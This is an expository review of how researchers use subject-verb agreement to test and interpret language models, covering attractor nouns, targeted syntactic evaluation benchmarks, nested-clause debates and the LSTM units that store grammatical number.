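# Syntactic agreement as a model organism for studying language model internals

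## What subject-verb agreement is and why it suits the study of language models

English verbs change form to match the number of their subject, a rule linguists call number agreement. A singular subject takes a singular verb ("the key is on the table") and a plural subject takes a plural one ("the keys are on the table"). For about ten years, researchers have used this rule to study language models, which produce text by predicting one word after another. They first asked whether the models follow the rule, then which internal parts are responsible. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) attribute this interest to the fact that the rule is short and exact, yet simple word statistics do not capture it.

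### The rule and the nouns that get in its way

Apart from "be", English verbs have separate singular and plural forms only in the third person of the present tense ("the boy runs", "the boys run"); "be" also has them in the past. The agreement rule has few exceptions. "Trousers" takes a plural verb though it names one thing, and "committee" takes a singular verb in American English though it names several people. British speakers may use a plural verb with "committee".

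A verb agrees in number with the head of its subject, the noun that the rest of the subject phrase describes. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the head is "keys", so the verb is plural even though the singular noun "cabinet" stands right before it. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), the study that opened this line of work, uses the term "attractor" for a noun that comes between the head and the verb and differs from the head in number. A noun in the same position with the same number as the head is harmless, because agreeing with either noun gives the same verb form.

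The most obvious shortcut, making the verb agree with the nearest noun, fails when that noun is an attractor. It works most of the time, because the subject is usually next to its verb or nothing misleading comes between them. It fails on the cabinet sentence and on one that Linzen and colleagues found in Wikipedia, "the ratio of men who survive to the women and children who survive is", where three plural nouns separate "ratio" from its verb.

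Another shortcut is to predict each word from a fixed number of words before it, as older statistical models called n-gram models do. Linzen and colleagues give the example "the building on the far right that's quite old and run down is". Ten words separate "building" from "is", so a window of five or even ten words doesn't include the subject when the model predicts the verb. A wider window would still miss the subject in some sentences, since English has no limit on how many words can come between a subject and its verb.

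People also make agreement errors when there is an attractor. In *Broken Agreement*, Bock and Miller (1991) played the openings of sentences to 40 students, who had to repeat each opening quickly and finish the sentence however they liked. The students chose the wrong verb form 50 times after openings with a singular head and a plural second noun, such as "the key to the cabinets". They did so 7 times after openings with a plural head and a singular second noun, such as "the keys to the cabinet", and 6 times after control openings, where both nouns had the same number. Errors made up 17% of the number-marked verbs after mismatched openings, so the students usually got the verb right even under conditions meant to provoke mistakes.

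Longer openings did not cause more agreement errors. Bock and Miller lengthened half of the openings ("the key to the ornate Victorian cabinets"), and the students had far more trouble repeating the long ones, but with a singular head and a plural second noun they made exactly 25 agreement errors in the short versions and 25 in the long. In a second experiment, attraction did not depend on whether the second noun named a living thing. Plural nouns misled speakers far more often than singular ones, and Bock and Miller concluded that speakers were not simply mistaking the nearest noun for the subject, since that would have produced about as many errors with singular nouns as with plural ones.

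Language models also do worse on sentences with an attractor. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) cites a series of studies that found this, and raises the possibility that models rely on surface patterns instead of a general rule. But attraction errors don't prove that a model lacks the rule, since Bock and Miller's students presumably knew it and still made such errors. To find out whether a model has the rule, researchers have to look at how it arrives at its choice.

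### What is inside a language model

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "is" and "are" are one token each.) After "the keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned the agreement rule gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Nearly all current work concerns one design, the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail.

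A transformer first turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector h after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each word position has its own, so "the keys to the cabinet" has five.

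The attention output comes from a set of attention heads. Each head computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, takes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on one position at a time. It consists of many neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the stream and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response. A neuron's activation is its value after the nonlinearity, a simple function that lets the network do more than add and multiply. Pythia-1b, a small open model that Yao and colleagues study, has 16 layers, each with 8 heads and 8,192 neurons, for a total of 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons.

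The model predicts the verb from the stream at the last word, "cabinet", but the verb has to agree with "keys", three positions earlier. Only attention heads move information between positions, so at least one head has to bring the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb.

To produce a prediction, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix and so obtains one score, or logit, for each word in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. For two competing words the total cancels out, which leaves

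log [p(are) / p(is)] = logit(are) − logit(is).

This logit difference is the standard measure of how strongly a model prefers the correct verb. The final vector is a sum of everything the heads and neurons have added, and multiplication by a matrix preserves sums. If the rescaling before the last step is treated as fixed, the logit difference therefore splits into a separate contribution from each component. Researchers can use this to measure how far a given head pushed the model directly towards "are". Measuring the head's indirect effects, which pass through later components, requires other tools.

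One such tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal vectors, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field that tries to explain networks by their internal workings, warns that probes can succeed on vectors with no causal connection to the output, and recommends treating their results as hypotheses.

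Researchers test such a hypothesis by intervening, which means changing something inside the model and watching the output. In ablation, they set a component's value to zero or to its average and check whether the preference for the right verb shrinks. In activation patching, they run the model on "the key to the cabinet" and on "the keys to the cabinet", then take a component's value from one run and insert it into the other. If replacing a single head's output in this way moves the preference from "is" to "are", that head is passing on the subject's number.

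### Three steps that any mechanism must perform

Yao and colleagues break the task into three steps. A model has to recognise and store the subject's number, carry it to the position where it predicts the verb, and favour the matching verb form there. In the cabinet sentence, the first step happens at "keys" and the last at "cabinet", and attention carries the number between them.

These steps describe the task but don't specify how a network performs it. Bock and Miller observed that a speaker must either keep the subject's number in mind until the verb or retrieve it when the verb comes. The recurrent networks that Linzen and colleagues tested have to do the first, because they read a sentence word by word and carry information forward in a running memory. A transformer can do the second, retrieving the number from the subject's position when needed.

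"Cabinet" complicates these three steps because it also has a number. A model that encodes number on nouns will presumably encode it there too, at the position where it must choose the verb. The mechanism therefore has to select the head's number from among several and keep the attractor's number from changing the choice of verb, and this is the part that requires some sensitivity to sentence structure.

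### Why agreement is convenient to study

Subject-verb agreement is convenient to study partly because it has a right answer that hardly anyone disputes, so nobody has to grade or interpret a model's reply. The answer also fits into one word, so a researcher can measure the behaviour by comparing two logits, without generating any text.

Controlled comparisons are also easy to make. Adding an "s" to "key" changes which verb form is correct and leaves the rest of the sentence alone, so the two versions form a minimal pair. Yao and colleagues generated 400 such pairs from templates to find the relevant components and another 192 to test them on the same construction. They used only nouns and verbs that are a single token in both singular and plural, so that each value from one run has a counterpart at the same position in the other.

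Ordinary text supplies many examples. Linzen and colleagues took about 1.35 million test cases from Wikipedia by finding present-tense verbs and cutting each sentence off just before the verb. The original writer's verb form serves as the answer, so the researcher does not have to identify the subject. Most of these sentences are easy, but researchers can easily make them harder by adding a second or third attractor, putting the attractor inside a relative clause, or dropping the word that introduces the clause ("the landmarks this article lists here are").

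Agreement also depends on sentence structure, which is what makes it worth studying. Linzen and colleagues compare "the toys of the boy" with "the toys that the boy". The next verb should be plural after the first phrase, to match "toys", but singular after the second, because "boy" is now the subject of a new clause ("the toys that the boy likes"). Changing "of" to "that" changes which noun the verb agrees with, even though the nouns and their order stay the same. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) gives a similar reason for choosing agreement, namely that it combines number, the recognition of structure and word forms in one small task.

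However, Sharkey and colleagues criticize the habit of choosing tasks because they are simple to define and study. They call it "streetlight interpretability" and say that it gives a misleading impression of how hard other tasks would be. Whether this objection applies to agreement depends on what researchers expect to learn from it, and the comparison with biology is useful here.

### Two meanings of "model organism"

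Biologists know a great deal about fruit flies, mice and the roundworm *C. elegans*, mostly because these animals are easy to keep, breed and experiment on. Big Biology's *Life in the lab* quotes a 2011 definition by the philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli, who describe model organisms as species studied extensively in the hope that the results will apply to other organisms, especially more complex ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) defines two terms from their later work. The representational target is the phenomenon that the organism stands in for, and the representational scope is the range of other species to which the results extend.

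The target of agreement research is how a language model stores, moves and acts on a piece of information. Its scope is the set of other behaviours that work in a similar way, and nobody can identify those behaviours from the agreement results alone.

Being easy to study does not by itself make agreement a good model organism. The physiologist August Krogh held that for many problems there is some animal in which they are most convenient to study, such as the squid, whose very large nerve fibre made electrical measurements much easier. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that animals chosen on this principle usually do not support generalisation as model organisms can. Agreement is clearly convenient to study, but it is harder to establish whether findings about it generalise as widely as findings about the fruit fly. Standardised laboratory strains, which have little natural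 variation, give repeatable results but can be less representative, and something similar may be true of template sentences built on phrases like "the key to the cabinet".

Sharkey and colleagues apply the idea of a model organism to whole networks and find no consensus on which network the field should use. They would like one that is open, inexpensive to use, representative of many systems, and available in several versions trained from different random starting points. The Pythia models meet several of these conditions, and Yao and colleagues used ten such versions of one Pythia model. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that work on small models, or on selected subtasks of larger ones, can encourage methods that fail in the settings that matter for safety.

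"Model organism" has a second meaning in AI safety. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a proposal from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, called for "in vitro demonstrations" of dangerous failures such as deception. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger likened this to mouse studies in which scientists build an example of a disease in the laboratory to understand it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) defines a model organism in this sense as a model that researchers have deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour, as a simplified stand-in for faults that arise by themselves. Agreement is a model organism in the same sense as the fruit fly, because models acquire it from ordinary training on text and researchers have to work out a mechanism they did not put there.

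## Testing agreement from a model's outputs

The standard test of agreement, known as targeted syntactic evaluation, uses only a model's probabilities. A researcher gives the model a prefix, the part of a sentence that comes before the verb, and compares the probabilities it assigns to the singular and plural forms of one verb. The model is correct if it gives the grammatical form the higher probability. Accuracy is the share of sentences the model gets right.

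Suppose that after "the keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.20 and "is" 0.05. The remaining 0.75, which goes to words such as "were" and "in", is not counted. The model scores a point because "are" is more probable, and it would score the same point if the probabilities were 0.051 and 0.05. The logit difference, ln(0.20/0.05) ≈ 1.39, also measures the size of the preference. Now suppose that after "the key to the cabinets" the model wrongly prefers "are" (0.12) to "is" (0.09). If it gets the two versions without an attractor right, its accuracy over the four sentences is 75%.

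A model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would get 50% on these four sentences, and so would a model that always answered "is". Scoring the sentences with and without attractors separately distinguishes the two models, because the first gets every attractor sentence wrong and the others right, while the second gets half of each kind right.

### The 2016 experiment and its reversal

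Linzen and colleagues used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a kind of recurrent network that was then the usual design for language models. In their main experiment, they trained an LSTM with 50 hidden units to predict only whether the coming verb was singular or plural, rather than to predict every word as a language model does. They trained it on about 121,500 labelled sentence prefixes from Wikipedia and tested it on 1.21 million others. It was wrong in 0.83% of cases. Errors increased with each additional attractor, but even with four the error rate was only 17.6%.

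For comparison, they trained a second network on only the nouns, in their original order. This network received "the keys to the cabinet" as "keys cabinet", with nothing to show which noun was the subject. It still got only 4.2% of sentences wrong, or 4.5% when the input also included pronouns and names. Since a system with almost no information about sentence structure can get about 95% of ordinary sentences right, high overall accuracy is weak evidence that a model has learned grammar.

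The difference appears in sentences where the last noun before the verb is an attractor. On these, the network that received only common nouns was wrong 46.4% of the time, against about 6% for the network that received every word. With four attractors, the common-noun network's error rate reached 84%, far worse than guessing. Almost all the evidence about syntax comes from these sentences, which are a small part of the test set, and later researchers have either reported results on them separately or built test sets in which they are common.

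Linzen and colleagues then trained an LSTM of the same size as a language model, without labels for grammatical number. Its overall error rate was 6.78%, higher than that of the networks that received only nouns. Jia (2019), in a blog post on the paper *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, gives the model's error rate as 33% with one attractor and 70% with four. A Google language model with about a billion parameters did little better, with an error rate of 28.5% after a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that a network could not learn agreement from next-word prediction alone and needed explicit training on the task.

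Two papers overturned this conclusion in 2018. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained larger LSTM language models on 90 million words of Wikipedia and tested them on the 2016 sentences. The models were nearly as accurate as the explicitly trained 2016 network. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) also found that LSTM language models learn agreement if they have enough capacity. Jia reports that their 350-unit model made errors on 1.3% of sentences with no attractor, 3.0% with one and 13.8% with four. The explicitly trained 2016 network made more errors on sentences with attractors, 4.1% with one and 17.6% with four.

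Capacity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Google model had 8,192 units in each layer and still did badly. Its training text doesn't explain the failure either, because Kuncoro and colleagues also trained an LSTM on the same billion-word corpus, and it had a 20% error rate on sentences with four attractors. On those sentences, the Google model did worse than a model that always answers "singular". Gulordava and colleagues stress careful tuning of the training settings but leave open which differences mattered.

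Kuncoro and colleagues also tested whether information about sentence structure helps. Adding symbols for the parse tree to the training text made no difference to an LSTM, but a network that followed the tree to combine words phrase by phrase cut the error rate on sentences with four attractors to 9.4%.

### Sentences without meaning

A model might also get agreement right by relying on word meanings. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. Gulordava and colleagues removed this cue by replacing every content word with a random word of the same grammatical type and form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The new sentence is nonsense, but "finds" must still be singular.

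When the sentences stopped making sense, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 74.1% in English, from 92.1% to 85.5% in Italian, from 94.7% to 80.8% in Hebrew and from 96.1% to 88.8% in Russian. The English figures are based on only 41 original sentences. Italian speakers who took the same test also dropped about six points, from 94.5% to 88.4%, so a drop of this size does not show that the model's grammar is weaker than theirs.

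The nonsense test does not remove every shortcut. Gulordava and colleagues also tested an LSTM that could use only five words at a time, too few to include the subject in many of these sentences. It got 58.2% of the English nonsense sentences right, but 78.0% of the Italian and 85.7% of the Russian. In languages with rich word endings, a nearby word often shows the grammatical number too. In the Italian for "a useless but at least festive and youthful movie", all three adjectives are singular, so a model can copy the number of the last adjective from the one before it.

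### Templates and transformers

Hard sentences are rare in ordinary text, so Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, generated them. They wrote templates for agreement and two other grammatical phenomena, then filled them with every combination of words from short lists to produce about 350,000 minimal pairs. They compared the probabilities of whole sentences, which also works when the two sentences in a pair differ before the end or in more than one word. A model that used only the preceding four words scored about 50% on every construction with words between the subject and the verb.

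An LSTM language model did well when the subject was next to its verb and badly in almost all other cases. In sentences like "the authors that the minister likes laugh", with a plural subject and a singular noun in the relative clause, it was right only 18% of the time. Its accuracy was 83% when both nouns were singular and 50% when both were plural. Neither of the last two cases contains an attractor, so the difference suggests a default preference for singular verbs. Accuracy also depended on the verb. In the simplest sentences, the LSTM always got "is" and "are" right, but it got "swims" right only 60% of the time.

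These scores are sensitive to training and to the format of the test sentences. *Scalable Syntax-Aware Language Models Using Knowledge Distillation* (2019) reports that a retrained LSTM of the same size matched or exceeded people on 7 of the 15 constructions, and that accuracy on some of them varied widely between training runs. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) reports that capitalising the test sentences substantially raised an LSTM's accuracy on most templates. A low score can therefore reflect a mismatch between the test sentences and the training text.

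Marvin and Linzen cite a study in which a transformer, a model built on attention alone, made three times as many agreement errors as an LSTM. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, expected similar results from BERT, a transformer that fills in a missing word from the words on both sides. He hid the verb in each sentence and compared BERT's scores for the singular and plural forms. On the Wikipedia sentences, BERT was right 96 to 97% of the time, whether there was one attractor or four. The table compares accuracy, in percent, on some of the templates.

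| Construction | Example | LSTM (Marvin and Linzen) | People (Marvin and Linzen) | BERT-Base (Goldberg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject next to verb | the author *laughs* | 94 | 96 | 100 |
| Inside a complement clause | the bankers knew the officer *smiles* | 99 | 93 | 83 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | the farmer near the parents *smiles* | 57 | 85 | 85 |
| Across a subject relative clause | the officers that love the skater *smile* | 56 | 88 | 84 |
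| Across an object relative clause | the farmer that the parents love *swims* | 50 | 85 | 89 |
| Inside an object relative clause | the farmer that the parents *love* swims | 84 | 78 | 95 |

Goldberg warns that the columns are not strictly comparable, because BERT learned from more text, it could use the words after the verb, and he had to drop verbs missing from its vocabulary. *Does BERT agree?* (2019) extended the test to many other languages and found that accuracy fell only slightly with distance and with the number of distracting nouns. It also notes that other words in a sentence can reveal the number, as a French article does for its noun.

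Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, extended the template method to a general benchmark of English grammar, with 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, six of them on subject-verb agreement. On those six, the transformer GPT-2 scored 89.0%, an LSTM 80.1% and individual human judges 90.9%. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the templates for producing implausible sentences with little variety of structure. Warstadt and colleagues had already argued that implausibility should not favour either sentence in a pair, since a sentence such as "Sam ran around some glaciers" is equally odd in both versions. The lack of variety is the more serious problem, because a model can pass a thousand sentences of one pattern by handling that pattern alone.

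### How the choice of verbs changes the score

Most templates use only a handful of verbs. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, argue that this blurs two separate questions. One is whether a model can give any verb the right form after a given prefix. The other is whether the verbs it would actually produce there have the right form. They propose a score for each:

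equally weighted score = share of verbs for which p(correct form) > p(wrong form)

model-weighted score = Σ p(correct form) / Σ [p(correct form) + p(wrong form)]

Both sums cover a large list of verbs. In the invented example from the start of this section, "are" had probability 0.20 and "is" had 0.05. Suppose the same model gives "fit" 0.002 and "fits" 0.004. The model would score 100% on a test that uses only "be" and 0% on one that uses only "fit". Its equally weighted score is 50%. Its model-weighted score is 0.202/0.256, or about 79%, because the model would rarely produce the verb it gets wrong.

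Newman and colleagues collected 3,562 verbs and, for each model, kept those whose singular and plural forms were both in its vocabulary. On complement clauses ("the bankers knew the officer smiles"), one version of BERT scored 89% with the original verbs, 67% when all verbs counted equally and 92% when verbs were weighted by the model's own probabilities. The scores differed less in most other constructions. Accuracy was lowest for verbs to which the model assigned very low probability in the context.

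The second score is enough for anyone who only wants grammatical text. The first, equally weighted score bears on whether the model has a rule, because the agreement rule applies to rare and common verbs alike. However, a low equally weighted score is ambiguous. The model may not have identified the subject's number, or it may have identified the number but not learned which form of a rare verb is plural.

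### Where models still make errors

Models already had little room to improve on the original English templates by 2021. Newman and colleagues found that the largest GPT-2 scored between 96% and 99% when a phrase or clause separated the subject from the verb. The more informative results now come from other languages.

Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) built *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, a test of about 128,000 minimal pairs in 101 languages. They took sentences from grammatically annotated collections and changed the verb so that it no longer matched its subject in number, person or gender. They first had to check that the change produces an error. In Turkish, for example, a plural subject usually takes a singular verb, so a model that prefers the singular is not making a mistake.

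Of the 42 models they tested, the best two, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion, averaged 90.2% accuracy. In English they scored about 99%. Llama scored 97.8% on the languages most common on the web and 81.1% on the least common 60% of languages. The less common languages aren't necessarily harder to learn. In 14 of the 101 languages, a small model trained on that language alone did significantly better than all the large ones, which suggests that the large models' training included too little text in these languages or gave it too little weight.

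Jumelet and colleagues also looked at what makes individual sentences difficult for the models. Attractors weakened the preference for the correct form, as in 2016, but distance between subject and verb did not. The preference was also weaker when the correct form splits into more tokens than the wrong one, which depends on how the vocabulary was designed, not on grammar. Versions of the models further trained as chat assistants were about three percentage points less accurate than the originals.

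Some constructions are hard for models because they are rare within a language. A Basque verb agrees with its subject, direct object and indirect object. In *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Kryvosheieva and Levy (2024) found that errors clustered in sentences with indirect objects, which are about one-eighth as common as subjects in annotated Basque text. In Swahili, verbs and adjectives must match the subject noun's class, which is one of 18. When a phrase separated the subject from the predicate, the models averaged 50.4% accuracy, no better than guessing, and the best model reached 60.1%. These multilingual models were older than the ones tested in MultiBLiMP, so current models would probably score higher.

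Results on case marking, a related phenomenon, also suggest that frequency matters. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (Gallagher and Heyer, 2026) tested whether seven models choose the right case ending for a noun. The models did worst on the ergative, an ending for certain subjects that occurs 475 times in the annotated corpus, compared with 11,438 times for the most common ending. Six of the models chose the ergative correctly at most 40% of the time, while guessing among the three endings would give 33%. The seventh, a larger model with additional training on Georgian, reached 84%.

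### The dispute over nested clauses

For English, the longest debate has been about clauses nested inside other clauses. In "the keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", "man" and its verb "holds" come between "keys" and its verb "are". *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports that an LSTM fell below chance on long inner dependencies like the one between "man" and "holds", while people stayed above it. Lakretz and Desbordes (2021) found the same for four transformers in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*. The transformers were nearly perfect on the short version ("the keys that the man holds"), but adding three words, such as "near the cabinet", brought them below chance.

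A score below chance is more informative than a score at chance. A model that had lost track of the subject would be right about half the time, so a lower score means that something is biasing it towards the wrong form. In the example, the nearest noun, "cabinet", cannot be the cause because it is singular, like "man". The only plural noun is "keys", the subject of the outer clause.

Lakretz and Desbordes took the result as evidence that transformers fail at recursive, structure-based processing. Andrew Lampinen objected in 2024 that the comparison was unfair because people in such experiments get instructions and practice, whereas the models had received only the test sentences. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes Lampinen's experiments, in which he put example sentences before each test sentence and tested two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model.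 With two examples, the version with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people, and the version with 70 billion did better than people on almost all the nested constructions. Both versions improved with eight examples.

The models probably did not learn the construction from the prompt, because two example sentences are very little to learn a recursive pattern from. According to Lampinen, they also contained less information than the instructions that people had received. However, Chinchilla is much larger than the transformers in the earlier studies, so the prompt may not fully explain its better performance. Either way, the results contradict the claim that transformers cannot handle these sentences. The original finding still holds for some smaller models, which systematically prefer the wrong verb when given no examples.

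Lappin concludes that language models now outperform people on agreement. He cites Oh and Linzen, who argue that this is because models have perfect access to a long stretch of earlier text, while human memory is limited. If so, a model could score higher than people without analysing sentences the way they do.

Understanding nested clauses may also be harder than choosing the right verb form in them. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested six models with comprehension questions on sentences with up to six levels of nesting. Half the sentences described plausible events and half described implausible ones with the same structure. As nesting grew deeper, accuracy fell and the gap between plausible and implausible sentences widened, because the models relied more on what usually happens in the world. Models that reason step by step were more accurate, but in their written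 reasoning they still chose a plausible reading over the one the grammar requires. An agreement test cannot detect this, because a model can match "chase" or "chases" to the right noun without working out who is chasing whom.

### A rule or a set of heuristics

We can't tell from these scores whether a model follows a general rule or combines several shortcuts. A model that always made the verb agree with the first noun would get every sentence like "the farmer near the parents smiles" right. It would fail on "the bankers knew the officer smiles", and Marvin and Linzen ruled out this shortcut because their LSTM scored 99% on such sentences. But a model could use the first noun by default, with one exception that switches to the next noun after a verb like "knew" and another that handles "that". With a dozen such exceptions, it might pass every template in the table without having what a linguist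 would call the agreement rule.

Researchers can write test sentences to expose only the shortcuts they have thought of, as Gulordava and colleagues did for word meaning. Other shortcuts are harder to find in more accurate models. Marvin and Linzen could infer that their LSTM preferred singular verbs because it made so many errors, but a model that is right 99% of the time leaves few errors to study.

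A model's errors don't prove that it lacks the rule, either. People who know the rule make errors too, and the nested-clause experiments show that a model's score can depend heavily on the test conditions.

The two explanations predict different things about the model's internals. If the model has a general mechanism, the same internal record of the subject's number should control the verb's form across many constructions, and changing that record should change the verb in all of them. A collection of separate shortcuts would not need a shared record.

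## How a recurrent network remembers the subject's number

Researchers first looked for a shared record of the subject's number in LSTMs. Most examined the networks that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. Each network has two layers of 650 units, 1,300 in all.

### The memory cell and its gates

Each unit of an LSTM has a memory cell, which holds a single number, and three gates that control the cell. At word t, the cell's content C changes according to

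C(t) = f(t) × C(t−1) + i(t) × C̃(t)

and the unit's output h is

h(t) = o(t) × tanh(C(t)).

The gates f, i and o take values between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old content stays in the cell, from nothing at 0 to everything at 1. C̃ is the candidate new content, between −1 and 1, and the input gate i sets how much of it enters the cell. The function tanh squeezes the cell's content into the range from −1 to 1, and the output gate o sets how much of the result the rest of the network receives at this word.

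The network recomputes all three gates at every word. For the forget gate, the formula is

f(t) = σ(W x(t) + V h(t−1) + b),

where x(t) is the layer's input at this word, h(t−1) is the layer's output at the previous word, W and V are learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The other two gates have the same form with their own weights. Since V links every unit's last output to every gate in the layer, one unit can open or close the gates of another.

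A cell can carry the subject's number to the verb only if its forget gate stays near 1 and its input gate stays near 0 at every word in between. Small losses compound, so a forget gate of 0.9 would leave only 59% of the content after five words.

### Where the number gets lost

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained probes to read the verb's correct number from ten parts of the English network: the outputs, cell contents and three gates of each layer. The probe on the second layer's cell contents did best. It was right 91% of the time when the network went on to choose the right verb, and 65% of the time when the network chose the wrong one.

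They then trained a separate probe for each word position and tested it at all the others. The sentences had five words between the subject and the verb, and the third of these was an attractor. A probe trained at the subject did poorly a few words later, but probes trained on the words in between worked at one another's positions. The network seems to encode number one way when it reads the subject and then another way that lasts until the verb. In sentences where the network got the verb's number wrong, the probes already did worse at the subject and the next word, before the attractor appeared, and their accuracy fell below chance after it.

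To test whether the network uses the information the probes detect, Giulianelli and colleagues paused it just after the subject. They slightly changed its cell contents and outputs to move the probe's prediction towards the correct number, then let the network process the rest of the sentence. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". With the change, it gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on Gulordava and colleagues' English sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense versions.

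The first gain is just three of the 41 original sentences. The second is about 18 out of 369, which is better evidence. The method requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it can test a network but not repair one. It does show that the pattern the probes pick up affects the verb, but each probe reads a whole layer, so the probes don't show which units hold the number.

### Two units that carry number

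Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, searched the same English network for those units. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and retested the network on template sentences, 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. Two units stood out. Zeroing unit 776 hurt accuracy only when the subject was plural, and zeroing unit 988 hurt it only when the subject was singular. The table gives accuracy in percent; a dash means a drop of less than ten points.

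| Example | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82 |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
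| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |

When an attractor comes between subject and verb, removing the unit that tracks the subject's number lowers the network's accuracy to roughly chance. The units also matter when only adverbs come between subject and verb, so the network relies on them somewhat even when distance is the only difficulty. On the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing unit 988 had no comparable effect.

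In "the boys near the car greet", unit 776's forget gate drops at "boys" and clears the cell. Its input gate opens, and the cell takes in a negative value, which is how this unit encodes a plural subject. At "near", the forget gate is close to 1 and the input gate is mostly, but not completely, closed. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this delay in closing helps with compound nouns such as "the school buses", where the second noun carries the number. By "car", the input gate has closed. With f = 1 and i = 0, the update equation reduces to C(t) = C(t−1), so the singular "car" cannot change the cell's value.

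"Car" is also the last word before the verb, and here the output gate opens, letting the unit's negative output reach the final layer. The weights from unit 776 to plural verb forms are also negative, and the product of two negative numbers is positive, so the score of "greet" rises relative to that of "greets".

Unit 988 follows the same steps for singular subjects, so its input gate stays shut at "boys". The positive weights on the connections between the two units help keep it shut, because a negative output from unit 776 pushes the input and forget gates of unit 988 towards zero.

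### Units that follow the latest noun

The network still handles "the boys greet" without unit 776 because other units also encode number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the subject's number from all the cells except the two number units, then tested it at later words. The classifier stayed accurate for several words, but its predictions reversed at the attractor. They identified ten units in the second layer that follow this pattern, each encoding the number of the most recent noun. Removing these ten units together reduced accuracy on easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten did.

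These short-range units in effect implement the nearest-noun shortcut, alongside a mechanism that ignores attractors. If they keep a noun's number for only a few words, an attractor close to the verb should interfere more with agreement than an earlier one. Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer found this pattern in two neural networks and in people, with sentence length held constant (*Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement*, 2023). They add that standard theories of human attraction errors may also explain it.

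The short-range units may cause many of the network's mistakes. Lakretz and colleagues report that when the network chose the wrong verb, the two long-range units nearly always still held the right number, though they did not measure this systematically. This seems to conflict with what Giulianelli and colleagues found, which is that the number is already poorly encoded when the network reads the subject. But their probes read the short-range units as well as the long-range ones, and their sentences came from Wikipedia, where the network may fail to recognise the subject. Neither experiment shows which kind of failure is more common.

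### A unit that tracks the clause

The number units work only if their gates open at the subject and stay closed at other nouns, so something in the network has to distinguish the subject from those nouns. To find units that track sentence structure, Lakretz and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts each word's depth in the parse tree from the activity of all units. They chose the sentences so that depth did not simply grow with a word's position. The regression explained about 85% of the variation in depth and gave a few units unusually large weights.

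One of them, unit 1150, stays positive from the subject to the main verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between, and then drops sharply. Its weights to the two number units' forget gates are 8 and 11 standard deviations above the average connection, and its weights to their input gates are 16 and 7 below. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which preserves the stored number. When it turns negative after the verb, the number units can store the number of a new subject.

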